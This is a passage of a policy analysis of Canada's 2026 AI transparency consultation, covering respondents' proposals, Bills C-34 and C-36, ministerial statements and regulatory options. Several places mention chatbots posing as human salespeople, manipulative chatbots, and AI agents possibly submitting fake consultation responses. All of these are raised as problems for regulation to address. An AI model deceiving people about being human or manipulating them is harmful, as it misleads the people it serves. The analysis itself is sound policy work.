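Companies can adjust their safeguards country by country, as Chhabra told senators, so Canadians may not benefit from the European measures without a law of their own. Canadian businesses that sell only at home also have no European duties. A Canadian law would therefore help those businesses' customers most, but compliance would be a new cost for the businesses.

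That cost is the main concern in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, an article from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), an Ontario think tank. It argues that Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies follow Canadian standards, and that another layer of rules could price Canadian firms out of the markets they are trying to enter. More than 98% of the country's technology firms are small or micro-sized, and 85% have fewer than ten employees.

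This is a good argument against separate Canadian requirements, but a weaker one against rules that a company can meet with a notice or watermark it already uses in Europe. The expense for a small firm would also depend on the duty. A five-person company that builds chatbots could add an opening notice in an afternoon, but would struggle to develop a text watermark unless the model it builds on already had one. A shop that buys the finished chatbot would have even less to do under the European approach, which makes the provider responsible for the notice.

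The lack of evidence that labels work, which ISED acknowledged, is a better reason to wait. By December, the European labelling duty had applied for only four months, and the marking duty for older systems for only a few days. But Canada could keep working while it waited for results. A bill and its regulations would take years, so Parliament could pass the basic duty and leave the choice of marks to regulations written once more evidence is available. CBA National's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026) reported in October that the Canadian Bar Association prefers a risk-based approach over labelling every use of AI. A law with exemptions like Europe's would also fit that preference.

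The last objection is that new rules could cause friction with the United States. Solomon has cited US opposition to AI regulation, although Carney played down that risk for watermarking. Europe has not pressed Canada to take its side. *EU won't 'lecture' Canada as it presses ahead with tech and AI* (Karadeglija, 2025) reports that Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for democracy, said on a visit that he would not "lecture" the country.

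General American hostility to regulation is also weak evidence that Washington would retaliate over a transparency rule in particular. The risk seems lowest for notices telling customers they are talking to a chatbot, since several US states already require them. A company that has to give this notice in Maine would struggle to argue that the same requirement in Canada is a trade barrier.

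## September 2026: what respondents asked for

At least three detailed responses to the consultation were public by early December 2026. They came from Michael Geist, the law professor who advocates an AI Transparency Act; the Canadian Bar Association (CBA), which represents lawyers; and the digital rights group OpenMedia. All three want people to know more about AI than Canadian companies must now disclose, but they disagree about which duties should be law and how much AI-generated content needs a label.

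Three published responses do not necessarily represent the views of everyone who took part. People who filled in ISED's anonymous survey left no public record of their views, and organizations that emailed comments did not have to publish them. A group that campaigns in public has more reason to publish its comments than a company that prefers to lobby quietly.

Even ISED may have trouble telling who answered. OpenMedia (2026) told senators on 15 April that the government had not asked for identifying details in the 2025 sprint, so nobody knew how many of the 11,300 responses came from real Canadians rather than AI agents. Some respondents did describe themselves, but an agent could have invented those answers. The 2026 survey was also anonymous, which is a good reason to pay more attention to respondents' arguments than to how many people made them.

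Searches by name found no submission from the Privacy Commissioner, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, the software industry group BSA or the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions. General searches found none from AI companies, unions, Indigenous organizations or AI safety groups. This is weak evidence that they did not respond, because search engines can be slow to pick up new documents. Miller Thomson had urged its business clients to respond and offered to help them, so some companies probably responded.

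ISED gives 23 September as the closing date. Geist wrote in a post that day that the consultation had closed on the 22nd, but OpenMedia submitted its comments on the 23rd, so ISED's date is probably right.

### Geist's AI Transparency Act

Geist thinks transparency should be the starting point for any regulation of AI, and he links the lack of it to low public trust. His proposed act would require companies to:

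- publish their safety policies, including their rules for escalating a case;
- disclose which works they used to train their models;
- report every year on demands for user data from governments and police.

Geist had explained the same proposals to a Senate committee on 21 April. In *Addressing the AI Policy Challenge*, Geist (2026) argued that a minister should not need a meeting with OpenAI's executives to learn when the company bans users or contacts the police. Under his proposed act, anyone could look up the standard a case must meet before a company does more than flag content or ban an account.

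Bill C-34 would already make large chatbot companies publish some of this in their digital safety plans, except for confidential material. Geist's act would add little for these companies if it allowed the same exception. As a reasonable compromise, companies could publish which types of threat count and who decides, but withhold the words or patterns that trigger a review.

Geist wants the annual reports to count the demands that governments or police make about users or content, whereas Bill C-34 would have companies count the times they contacted police themselves. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a sharp rise in these demands would matter even to users who have done nothing wrong. Annual totals would rarely reveal an individual investigation, although a very small company might have to report a range instead of an exact number. The discussion paper did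 not ask about police demands, but ISED had welcomed views on other transparency issues.

Geist says transparency includes disclosing where companies use AI, but none of the three parts of his proposed act would require companies to tell people this. For example, an employer would not have to tell an applicant for a warehouse job that software had ranked her. In a separate part of his submission, on the discussion paper's five areas, he argues that Bill C-36 will not help much with automated decisions before 2030.

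In April, Geist also proposed changing privacy law to allow more flexibility for training data, combined with audits of the inferences that AI systems make. He was less worried about the personal information that goes into a model than about what the model can infer. For example, a shop's system might infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, although she never told anyone there. Audits could catch problems that a list of training data would miss, since sensitive inferences can come from items that aren't sensitive on their own.

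### The Canadian Bar Association's four recommendations

The Canadian Bar Association's (CBA) privacy and intellectual property sections prepared its response, which CBA National summarized on 22 October. The sections argue that a company should have to disclose its use of AI when that use materially affects people's ability to trust what they see, rather than whenever AI is present.

The CBA would require disclosure of AI-generated or altered content only where people would reasonably take it as authentic. It would not require a label if AI helped someone produce the content without changing what it represents. The association prefers tiered labels to a single "contains AI" tag. For example, one tier might cover pictures that AI made from scratch and another real photographs that someone altered.

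The CBA's second recommendation is that people should know when they are dealing with AI instead of a person, particularly where their rights are at stake. The CBA mentions public services and medical, financial, legal and employment settings. It also wants clarity about the acceptable limits of AI use in these settings, and extra protection for minors and vulnerable users.

The CBA recommends a risk-based framework for reporting AI incidents, coordinated with existing sector-specific and privacy-breach rules. It is concerned that separate AI reporting could produce duplicate and trivial reports that obscure the serious ones.

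The last recommendation deals with AI agents, which may need more personal information than someone would volunteer in a single exchange. To book a holiday, an agent could need a traveller's calendar, email, passport number and credit card. The CBA wants the government to divide responsibility clearly between deployers and platforms, define how long businesses keep records, and require them to exercise due diligence.

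Short retention periods protect privacy but can leave customers without evidence. If a company deleted its agent's log after a week, a customer who found an unexpected subscription on her monthly card statement could no longer show what she had told the agent to do. A period of a few months would suit most consumer purchases better.

A test based on trust is sensible, but it leaves much to companies' judgment. A small business may not know whether its use of AI "materially affects" how much customers trust a product picture. Critics made a similar complaint about AIDA, which left "high-impact systems" undefined. The government could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing worked examples.

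### OpenMedia's case for more than disclosure

OpenMedia (2026) based its comments partly on an AI survey it ran in 2025. The survey's respondents presumably care more about digital rights than most Canadians do, and they answered before the government published AI for All or the discussion paper.

OpenMedia supports disclosure but warns the government against treating it as the answer to every problem. A notice helps people choose only if they have another option. If every bank in town screens loan applications with AI, a borrower who learns this still cannot avoid it. The group thinks this problem will get worse if a few large companies dominate AI, as a few already dominate telecommunications and other digital services in Canada.

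OpenMedia wants the law to let people refuse consent, contest an AI system's decision and appeal to a human. It also wants companies to build consumer protections into their AI systems and make those protections auditable. The right to contest a decision would help a job applicant more than a notice would, if a federal law could apply to the employer.

A right to refuse would need limits. For example, a bank could not let customers opt out of fraud detection, because fraudsters would opt out. Appeals can become a formality if an employee has two minutes to review each case and nearly always agrees with the software. Bill C-36 would give people an explanation of significant automated decisions and a chance to respond. OpenMedia's proposal would go further if it let people insist on human involvement before the decision as well as after it.

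OpenMedia wants stronger regulation than the CBA does, but the two largely agree about notices. OpenMedia wants to avoid "disclosure fatigue", so it would reserve consumer notices for consequential decisions, uses of personal data, and points where people can choose a human or appeal. Neither approach would require a shop to disclose that AI sorts its invoices. But both could fail to require a notice when a chatbot poses as a person in a low-stakes conversation.

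OpenMedia also objects to the regulator proposed in Bill C-36, arguing that the Commission would sit within a ministry whose main interest is promoting AI investment. It wants the independent Privacy Commissioner to enforce privacy rights in AI cases. The concern is fair, but Commission members would have more protection than OpenMedia suggests, since Cabinet could remove them only for cause. Moving enforcement away from an agent of Parliament would still make the regulator less formally independent of government.

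### Positions from outside the consultation

Other groups expressed their views in other ways. SOCAN, which represents more than 200,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers, responded to AI for All. The Writers' Union of Canada, which has almost 3,000 members, launched a parliamentary petition two days before the consultation closed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), a technology industry group, had commented during the 2025 sprint.

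These positions help to fill in the disagreements, though nobody should treat them as answers to the discussion paper.

| Dispute | Broader or stricter duties | Narrower or more flexible duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law or voluntary measures | Geist: a transparency act. OpenMedia: binding rules and some bans | CBA: a mix of rules, standards and guidance. CCIA: existing standards |
| Developer or deployer | OpenMedia: protections built into AI systems | CCIA: emphasis on deployers |
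| Which AI content | OpenMedia: watermarks and standard icons | CBA: labels only where people would take the content as authentic |
| Training data | SOCAN and Geist: disclosure of the works used | CBA in 2025: secrecy for some parts of AI development |
| Incidents | Geist: public rules for escalating cases | CBA: a coordinated scheme that avoids low-value reports |

### A law or voluntary measures

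Geist and OpenMedia both want legislation. The act Geist proposes would mostly set out what companies must publish. OpenMedia wants rules that apply before harm occurs, are stricter for riskier systems, and forbid clearly harmful or manipulative AI behaviour.

A narrow act would probably be easier to pass because Parliament would not have to decide which systems are high-impact, one of the problems that made AIDA contentious. Geist told senators that his approach would address real concerns without locking in rules that might not fit a fast-moving technology. But a company could comply by publishing a bad policy. A chatbot provider, for example, could state that it never contacts police, even about an explicit threat. Customers and politicians could then press the company to change the policy, but that may take too long for someone in danger.

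OpenMedia's bans would act more directly, but "manipulative" is hard to define. Advertising also tries to influence people, and a chatbot urging a smoker to quit may use some of the same techniques as one urging her to keep paying for a subscription. Parliament could more easily add harmful behaviours to Bill C-34's list one at a time than ban manipulation in general.

CCIA had urged governments to use existing standards and to prefer continuous testing to rigid checklists. Tests can reveal more than a form that a company fills in once a year, but they help its customers only if the company shares the results. The gaps in the Code's list of signatories also give the government some reason to doubt that voluntary measures would reach the largest AI companies.

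The CBA would combine clearer rules on liability, records and data protection with international standards, guidance, procurement requirements, research funding and literacy programmes. This is close to ISED's list of tools. It is probably the most workable approach, but it does not settle what to make compulsory, which is the hardest choice.

### Developers or deployers

CCIA wanted governments to distinguish clearly between the responsibilities of developers and deployers, with an emphasis on deployers. One good argument for this is that an employer using hiring software may be the only one who knows whether a recruiter reads the rankings or the software rejects applicants automatically.

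Deployers have noticed that they could be held responsible. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* warned human resources departments that they would "own the compliance problem" for AI tools they buy. The warning was premature, because ISED had asked who should be responsible but had not decided. Still, it shows why employers may resist an approach the technology industry prefers.

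Deployers also depend on developers for information, and a company with 20 employees cannot easily persuade a large AI developer to share documents. A duty on deployers would therefore need a matching duty on developers, as in the 2023 amendments to AIDA. OpenMedia's proposal for auditable design features would also apply mainly to developers, because few businesses can redesign a chatbot they bought.

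Geist's act avoids some of this dispute, because the company that trained a model is the one that knows which works it used, and the company that runs a chatbot sets its own policy on contacting police. Demands for user data are more complicated, because a shop and the company behind its chatbot might each hold a copy of the same conversation. Each would then have to report the demands it received.

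### All AI content or only deceptive content

Some of ISED's borderline cases are fairly clear under the CBA's test. A photograph that a smartphone sharpened with AI would not need a label, because it still represents the same scene. It would need one if a weapon were added, because that would change what it represents. An AI-drafted article that a journalist mostly rewrote would probably not need a label.

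The CBA's test is harder to apply to music. Suppose an AI system writes and performs an album, and a streaming service credits it to an invented band. The album does not imitate a real singer or misstate any fact about the world, but some listeners would still feel deceived when they learned that the band did not exist, and musicians would want them to know. Whether the test required a label would depend on what "authentic" means for a song.

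OpenMedia would cover more of this material. It is concerned about both deception and "AI slop", low-quality content that people generate in bulk. It recommends visible and invisible watermarks, provenance metadata, and a standard set of icons and categories. SOCAN also wants the law to require labels and identification for AI-generated content.

Invisible marks carry less risk that people will stop noticing labels. Generators could add a hidden mark to all their output, and platforms could show a label only where content might mislead. A streaming service could use the same marks to let subscribers filter out AI-generated songs. This would meet most of OpenMedia's aims without much conflict with the CBA's, although it would miss content from generators that do not add marks.

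OpenMedia also proposes promoting C2PA records for content that people made without AI. A news agency's photographer could attach a record when she takes a picture, and readers could check that the picture came from her camera. These records have a large advantage over labels for AI content because they do not depend on the cooperation of people who make fakes. But somebody who films a wildfire on an old phone would have no record, and viewers might wrongly dismiss the video. A missing record should therefore never count as proof that something is fake.

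### Training data and trade secrets

Creators' groups agree that AI companies should disclose the works they train on. After the government launched AI for All, news and cultural organizations complained that it had not taken a position on copyrighted content (Karadeglija, 2026, *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright after Ottawa releases AI strategy*). In July, CDCE (2026), the coalition of cultural organizations, asked for the strategy to reflect the cultural issues AI raises more fully. SOCAN welcomed the strategy's support for labelling but called it only a first step, and urged the government to make AI companies track and disclose the songs they use.

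Tracking may be as important as disclosure, because a company that did not record which songs were in its data may be unable to list them accurately later. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of Music Creators* (2025), from the sprint, the Songwriters Association of Canada went further and asked companies to identify the works that contributed to each new piece of AI music. That is much harder than listing the training data, because a model learns a little from each of an enormous number of recordings.

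Geist and the creators disagree about what should happen after disclosure. He wants creators to be able to ask companies to remove their works, so a company could use a novel until its author objected. In *Writers' Union Petitions Parliament for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the Writers' Union of Canada asks for rules requiring companies to get permission first and pay for a licence. Its petition appeared on the House of Commons site on 21 September, and in just over 24 hours it had enough signatures to require a government response.

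An opt-out requires an author to check each company's list, find her book and send a request. By then, the model may already have learned from the book. Deleting the file from the company's data does not remove what the model learned, so the request may only affect later models.

Geist argues against requiring licences because developers might move their work and investment out of Canada, and might leave out Canadian works that cost more or are harder to include. He compares this with rules that were meant to support Canadian news on social media but resulted in less of it. Meta removed news from its platforms in Canada instead of paying publishers under a 2023 law.

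The comparison has some force, but it also creates a problem for Geist's own proposal. If thousands of Canadian authors opted out, their works would be missing from the training data too. Geist can reply that many would not bother to opt out, or would want their work included. But then his plan is better for Canadian representation in AI partly because some authors won't act, which is unlikely to reassure the Writers' Union.

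Companies may object to disclosure itself, arguing that a full list would help competitors. The Canadian Bar Association's *ISED consultation on artificial intelligence strategy*, from the 2025 sprint, accepted secrecy for certain components of AI development but preferred standards based on transparency and auditing for many others. Accepting some secrecy does not imply that book titles should be secret, and the four recommendations the CBA highlighted in 2026 do not settle whether they should be.

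A search tool could reduce the conflict. An author could enter her name or her book's title and learn whether a company had used the book, without seeing the rest of the data. The company could limit bulk searches to stop competitors from reconstructing the list, and an auditor could check the full list in confidence. But creators would have to trust the search results, and an unlabelled copy collected from a website could be hard to match to its author.

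### Public or confidential incident reports

The CBA's recommendation on incidents is more about which reports the government should collect than about who should see them. Coordination would be useful because a single incident could fall under several rules. Under PIPEDA, a business must report a breach of personal information to the Privacy Commissioner and notify the people affected if the breach creates a real risk of significant harm. If an AI assistant leaked patients' files from a private clinic, an AI rule might require a second report, and a rule for medical devices might require a third.

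A shared form could solve that problem, but coordination would not help where no regulator collects reports, as with discriminatory hiring software. The government would still need to name somebody to receive them.

The privacy rules also offer a middle option between full publicity and secrecy. The regulator gets the details, and people who may need to protect themselves get a notice. Researchers and other companies could later get a summary of what went wrong.

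Companies can reasonably object to publishing every report immediately, since an early report may be wrong or, as with the Copilot flaw, useful to attackers. But permanent secrecy would protect a company's reputation long after the danger had passed. A fixed publication deadline, extended only for continuing security risks, would address both concerns.

Geist's proposal that companies publish their safety policies could work alongside confidential reports. After a case like Tumbler Ridge, the public could compare what happened with the company's policy without seeing the user's conversations. The regulator would still need access to the case, because a company can publish a good policy and fail to follow it.

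## After 23 September 2026: what the government has signalled

When the Government of Canada announced the consultation in July, it said feedback "will inform the government's next steps" on safe, responsible and reliable AI, but it did not describe those steps or give a date for them. ISED also promised a "What We Heard" summary of the responses.

Solomon went slightly further in the same announcement, saying the consultation would give Canadians "a voice in shaping practical and effective transparency measures". This implies that there will be measures, whereas ISED had asked in its discussion paper whether further action was needed at all. But a minister's quotation in a news release is weak evidence of a decision, and "measures" could mean guidance or a literacy campaign as easily as a law.

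In the remarks journalists reported between the deadline and mid-November, Solomon did not announce a summary of responses, a transparency bill, a revised Code or a date for any of them. Some of these may still exist, since ISED could, for example, post a summary on its website without a speech from the minister.

### What Solomon has said

Solomon spoke about AI policy at least five times between 16 September and 3 December, mostly on safety, privacy and online harms. Only two of his reported statements bear on the consultation's subjects. He referred to chatbot rules on 23 September and mentioned incident reporting on 10 November.

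On 16 September, a week before the deadline, he told the ALL IN conference in Montréal that the government was setting up "a regulator with teeth", meaning the proposed Commission. According to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (2026), he said it would do more than "name and shame" big technology companies and could impose "billions of dollars in fines". The Commission's penalties would go up to 3% of global revenue, so a single penalty could exceed $1 billion only for a company with revenue above about $33 billion. A violation of the online safety rules lasting several days could cost more.

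Even a strong regulator can enforce only the duties that Parliament gives it. Under the two bills, the Commission could fine a large platform for failing to label synthetic content once the criteria for labels were in place, but not an AI developer just for refusing to describe its training data.

On 22 September Solomon discussed an international "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. The board would evaluate AI models before companies released them, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He had raised AI safety with other G20 countries four days earlier. Carney had said the previous week that a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

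The Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018, monitors risks to the world's financial system and coordinates the authorities that deal with them. Its recommendations do not legally bind its members. A similar board for AI would therefore depend on national governments to act on its findings. It might give them much more information about advanced models, but the public would benefit only if governments published some of it. Test results can contain details that would help an attacker, so governments would have a reason to keep part of them secret.

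The consultation closed the next day, and reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading the international effort. He said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" and pointed to its domestic legislation, including the proposed rules for chatbots, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). Those rules partly concern transparency, because Bill C-34 would require large chatbot companies to reduce the risk that their systems pose as people, but Solomon cited them as evidence of leadership on safety. He also mentioned a $150 million investment in the work of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher who is trying to build a safer kind of AI.

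Solomon gave a fuller answer in Vancouver on 10 November, when a journalist asked whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI and whether it had enough safeguards. He rejected the claim that "there's no regulation", pointing out that a company cannot release an AI medical device without approval (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). He was more worried about the most advanced models and the "alignment problem", the risk that an AI system does something other than what its makers intended.

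The medical example is accurate but does not help with many of the cases in the discussion paper. A regulator can ask about AI in a medical device before it reaches patients, but software that ranks job applicants usually has no such regulator.

Solomon then listed what the government was doing at home and abroad. He had tabled legislation that he said would let people have deepfakes taken down and would stop surveillance pricing. He also cited the planned regulator and the $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. He said the institute looks at model testing, evaluation, release and "incident reporting", and that Canada was working with the United Kingdom to track alignment problems. The technology stability board would let countries cooperate on the same four subjects.

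Incident reporting was one of the consultation's five areas, so this was his most relevant statement in the period. He did not answer ISED's main questions about who would have to report an incident, what would count as one, or whether the public would see the reports.

The right to have a deepfake taken down also differs from a label because it helps a person who has already found a fake video of herself, while a label is mainly for viewers, who may not know the video is fake.

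On 3 December, Solomon told a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that the world needed to set up a safety board very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Solomon and Carney had both been promoting the idea. Global News ran the story as *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), with a video in which Carney confirmed that a cyberattack on a government website had compromised some data.

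The tone differs noticeably from his first speech as minister in June 2025, in which he played down warnings. An international board still fits his view at the time that Canada should not restrict AI alone. A notice on a chatbot does not depend on international agreement in the same way, so progress on the board would be little indication of whether Canadians will get such a notice.

### What Canada signed in November

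On 9 November Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration by six countries and ten companies. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China.

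The promise on alerts is the closest the government has come since September to a commitment in one of the consultation's areas. An alert could be valuable if it reached other countries before attackers learned of the problem. For example, if a Toronto company found that its AI assistant could leak customers' files, as Microsoft's Copilot could have in 2025, the Canadian government could warn France. French organizations could then turn the assistant off until the company fixed the flaw.

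But Canadian law has no general duty to report AI incidents, so the government might never hear about the flaw. If the company had not signed the declaration, it would not even have made a voluntary promise to share an alert. A reporting law like the kind ISED raised in its discussion paper would make Canada's side of the promise more useful. The declaration does not require Canada to pass such a law, or require alerts between governments and companies to be public.

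### Bill C-34 in committee

MediaPolicy.ca reported on 5 December that the Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on Bill C-34 and would turn to amendments in the new year. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, repeatedly told the committee that he was "open to amendments". MediaPolicy.ca remarked that ministers always say this and rarely mean it. The government has a majority in the House, so opposition amendments are likely to pass only if Miller supports them.

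The hearings concentrated on Bill C-34's proposed ban on children under 16 holding accounts on large social media services, which has little to do with AI transparency. A service could get an exemption if the proposed Commission approved its digital safety plan, but the ban could start before the Commission is ready to approve plans.

Geist reported in November that the Conservative MP Jacob Mantle had cited government estimates in the October debate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to get organized and issue rules. In the meantime, Canadians of all ages might have to prove how old they are, even on services that later received an exemption. Geist told the committee on 1 December that it should remove the ban. He noted that France's Constitutional Council had struck down the core of a similar law in August, partly because it gave parents no say.

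Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, suggested delaying the ban until the Commission could assess the plans. She also wanted the bill to require every plan to address "addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation processes and interactive safeguards". With that requirement, users might learn more from the published versions of the plans about how an algorithm selects what they see.

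Other proposals covered different ground:

- The Conservatives want a narrower definition of hateful content, limited to the "intense and extreme" speech that criminal law covers.
- OpenMedia asked for a more independent Commission, protection of users' rights in the safety plans and a different approach to age checks, according to Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*.
- Miller has said publicly that he is interested in extending the bill to large gaming platforms such as Roblox.

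None of these would directly change the duty to label synthetic content or the rule against chatbots posing as people. MPs may still propose changes to both when the committee goes through the bill clause by clause. So far, the two provisions have attracted much less attention than the age limit, so they could pass as written.

That would leave their main uncertainties in place. Geist counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to be made later, 19 by Cabinet and 31 by the Commission. He supports much of the bill, including its duty on platforms to act responsibly, but objects that it does not specify which platforms it covers or what measures they must take. There would still be no criteria for labels.

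### Bill C-36 at second reading

Bill C-36 had made much less progress by the time Parliament returned from its summer break. The bill's status page, Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026), listed no debate, vote or committee meeting between the bill's introduction on 15 June and late July. Parliament still listed it at second reading in late August. In a trade press report from 19 September, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, Rijo (2026) expected Parliament to decide the bill's fate in the fall session.

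Those records predate most of the fall session, so they do not show what stage the bill had reached by December. On 10 November Solomon still described the right to deletion as something his legislation "will give" people. The bill had not reached a committee by late August, so no committee had yet changed the bill's rules on explaining automated decisions.

Both bills rely on the same regulator, so passing them at different times would have practical effects. If Bill C-34 passed a year before Bill C-36, the Commission could start work on social media and chatbots, but a borrower rejected by a bank's software would not yet have the new right to an explanation.

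### How long the last consultation took

The 2025 sprint offers one way to think about timing. ISED closed it on 31 October 2025, published its summary in early February 2026, and saw the government launch the national strategy on 4 June. Applying the same intervals to the 2026 consultation gives these dates:

| Step | After the 2025 sprint | Same interval after the 2026 consultation |
| --- | --- | --- |
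| Consultation closes | 31 October 2025 | 23 September 2026 |
| Summary of responses | Early February 2026, about 14 weeks later | End of December 2026 |
| Government policy | 4 June 2026, about 31 weeks later | End of April 2027 |

This comparison is not a forecast, because one earlier case is little evidence and the two consultations had different purposes. The government had already decided to produce a strategy when it held the sprint, but it has not decided to produce anything specific on transparency.

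The workload could speed up or delay the summary. ISED can presumably reuse the AI system that sorted the sprint's answers, and the narrower consultation may have attracted fewer people. But legal arguments about liability or trade secrets take longer to summarize than a wish for more public trust.

The policy's form would matter more, because a code needs far fewer approvals than a bill. If the government worked as quickly as it did on the 2023 Code, it would publish a revised code by late November 2026.

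### Amending the bills already in Parliament

Amending Bill C-34 would probably be the fastest way to make a few narrow duties legally binding. The committee is about to consider changes, and the government has the votes to pass them. One modest amendment would require large chatbot services to tell users at the start of each conversation that they are dealing with AI. The bill already treats posing as a human as a harmful behaviour, so the notice would fit the bill's purpose and spare companies some guesswork.

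Requiring image and video generators to add hidden marks would help platforms label synthetic content, but this duty would be harder to add to Bill C-34. The bill regulates social media and chatbot services, and the committee's amendments must normally fit its principle. Supporters could argue that the labelling duty can't work without reliable marks. Duties to publish details of training data or report incidents involving hiring software would be much further from the bill's subject.

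Timing is another obstacle. If ISED published its summary at the end of December, the committee would have the results when it started on amendments, but if publication took a few months longer, MPs might vote before they knew what respondents wanted. Miller also has to resolve a difficult argument over the age limit and may not want a second one over AI. He could reasonably leave the chatbot notice to the Commission, which could require it by regulation after the bill passes, although users would then have to wait for the Commission to act.

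The government could also use Bill C-36, which Solomon is responsible for, to introduce AI transparency rules. If the House has still not approved the bill in principle, the government could send it to committee before that vote so that members could widen its scope. They could then add a duty to tell people when software is making an important decision about them, so that people would not have to ask.

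The government does not appear to want this. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* describes Bill C-36's lack of AI-specific legislation like AIDA as deliberate. Keeping privacy and AI legislation separate makes sense because Bill C-27 combined them and never got out of committee. Adding a large AI section to Bill C-36 would risk delaying privacy reform a third time.

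### A separate transparency act

A separate act could cover all five areas of the consultation, including training data and AI agents, which the June bills hardly address. Geist has proposed a narrow version, and the ISED official Samir Chhabra did not rule out an overarching law when he spoke to senators in May. An act about disclosure would also avoid some of AIDA's hardest problems, because Parliament would not need to decide how companies must make every high-impact system safe.

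There is little sign that Solomon is preparing a transparency bill. When asked about safeguards on 10 November, he cited the bills he had tabled, the AI Safety Institute and the approval of medical devices, but did not mention a transparency law. This does not rule out a bill, since ministers often avoid announcing legislation before Cabinet approves it, but it suggests that transparency was not among his top priorities.

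A bill introduced at the end of April 2027 would have about two and a half years to pass before the election scheduled for October 2029. AIDA had almost exactly that long and did not pass before prorogation ended it. The present government has a majority, unlike Trudeau's at the time, and a shorter bill should need fewer hearings. But the government could still lose much of that time if it leaves the main choices to regulations and spends the committee stage defending them, as it has with Bill C-34.

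Companies that already follow foreign rules could also oppose a bill. The government could reduce some of that opposition by accepting notices, marks and summaries that satisfy European law. The dispute over training data would be harder to settle.

### A stronger Code

Revising the Code would be much quicker because ISED would not need Parliament's approval. The 2023 version does not cover several issues that later became important, such as what an AI agent may do with a user's money or when a chatbot company contacts the police. ISED could add both. It could also ask signatories to report each year on how they meet their commitments, and publish a list of those that do not report.

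Recent agreements give some reason to think large companies would sign. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the federal data centre principles in September and the Paris Call in November. Microsoft also signed the Paris Call. All three may be absent from the Code more because of its terms or lack of prominence than because they refuse to make voluntary commitments to Canada.

But companies may have signed the newer documents because they require little. The Paris Call has no deadlines, and the data centre principles do not cover AI models. A Code that required a description of training data could lose some of the companies Canada most wants to include. It would also be hard to reconcile with Solomon's promise of a regulator that does more than name and shame, since the current Code does not provide even for naming and shaming.

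Even a revised Code would probably not attract a dealership that wants customers to think its chatbot is a salesman.

### Standards and certification

The government has already started on this route with the Trusted AI Certification programme. ISED could add disclosure to its certification criteria. For example, it could require a certified chatbot to identify itself as AI and require the chatbot's maker to publish known failures. A school board or small business could then rely on the certificate without reading a long technical document.

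Standards would also help companies that work in several countries. Canada could adopt the file records C2PA has specified or the marks companies use to comply with European law. Government buyers could ask for either in contracts, which would create some demand before any law was in place.

One argument against relying on certification is that companies with something to hide don't have to apply. Certification would also help few of the people in ISED's examples. A job applicant does not choose the software that ranks her, so she does not benefit if a competing product is certified. For AI agents, the technical standards are not ready, and certifying products against an immature standard could lead customers to trust those products too much.

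### No new measure

The government could also publish its summary and leave the rest to Bills C-34 and C-36. The strategy committed it only to "work on AI transparency", and the consultation was arguably part of that work. One reasonable argument for waiting is that Europe's labelling rules have produced little evidence so far. Another is that some large AI companies may use their European marks in Canada without being required to.

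These reasons are weaker for chatbots. In July Solomon said that "Canadians need to know when they are interacting with AI systems". The two June bills would probably leave a car dealership free to pass its chatbot off as a human salesman, which he would find hard to reconcile with that statement.

He could combine several of these routes, with a revised Code or a standard in 2027 and legislation later. The previous government tried the same sequence with the Code and AIDA, and the Code is still voluntary after more than three years.
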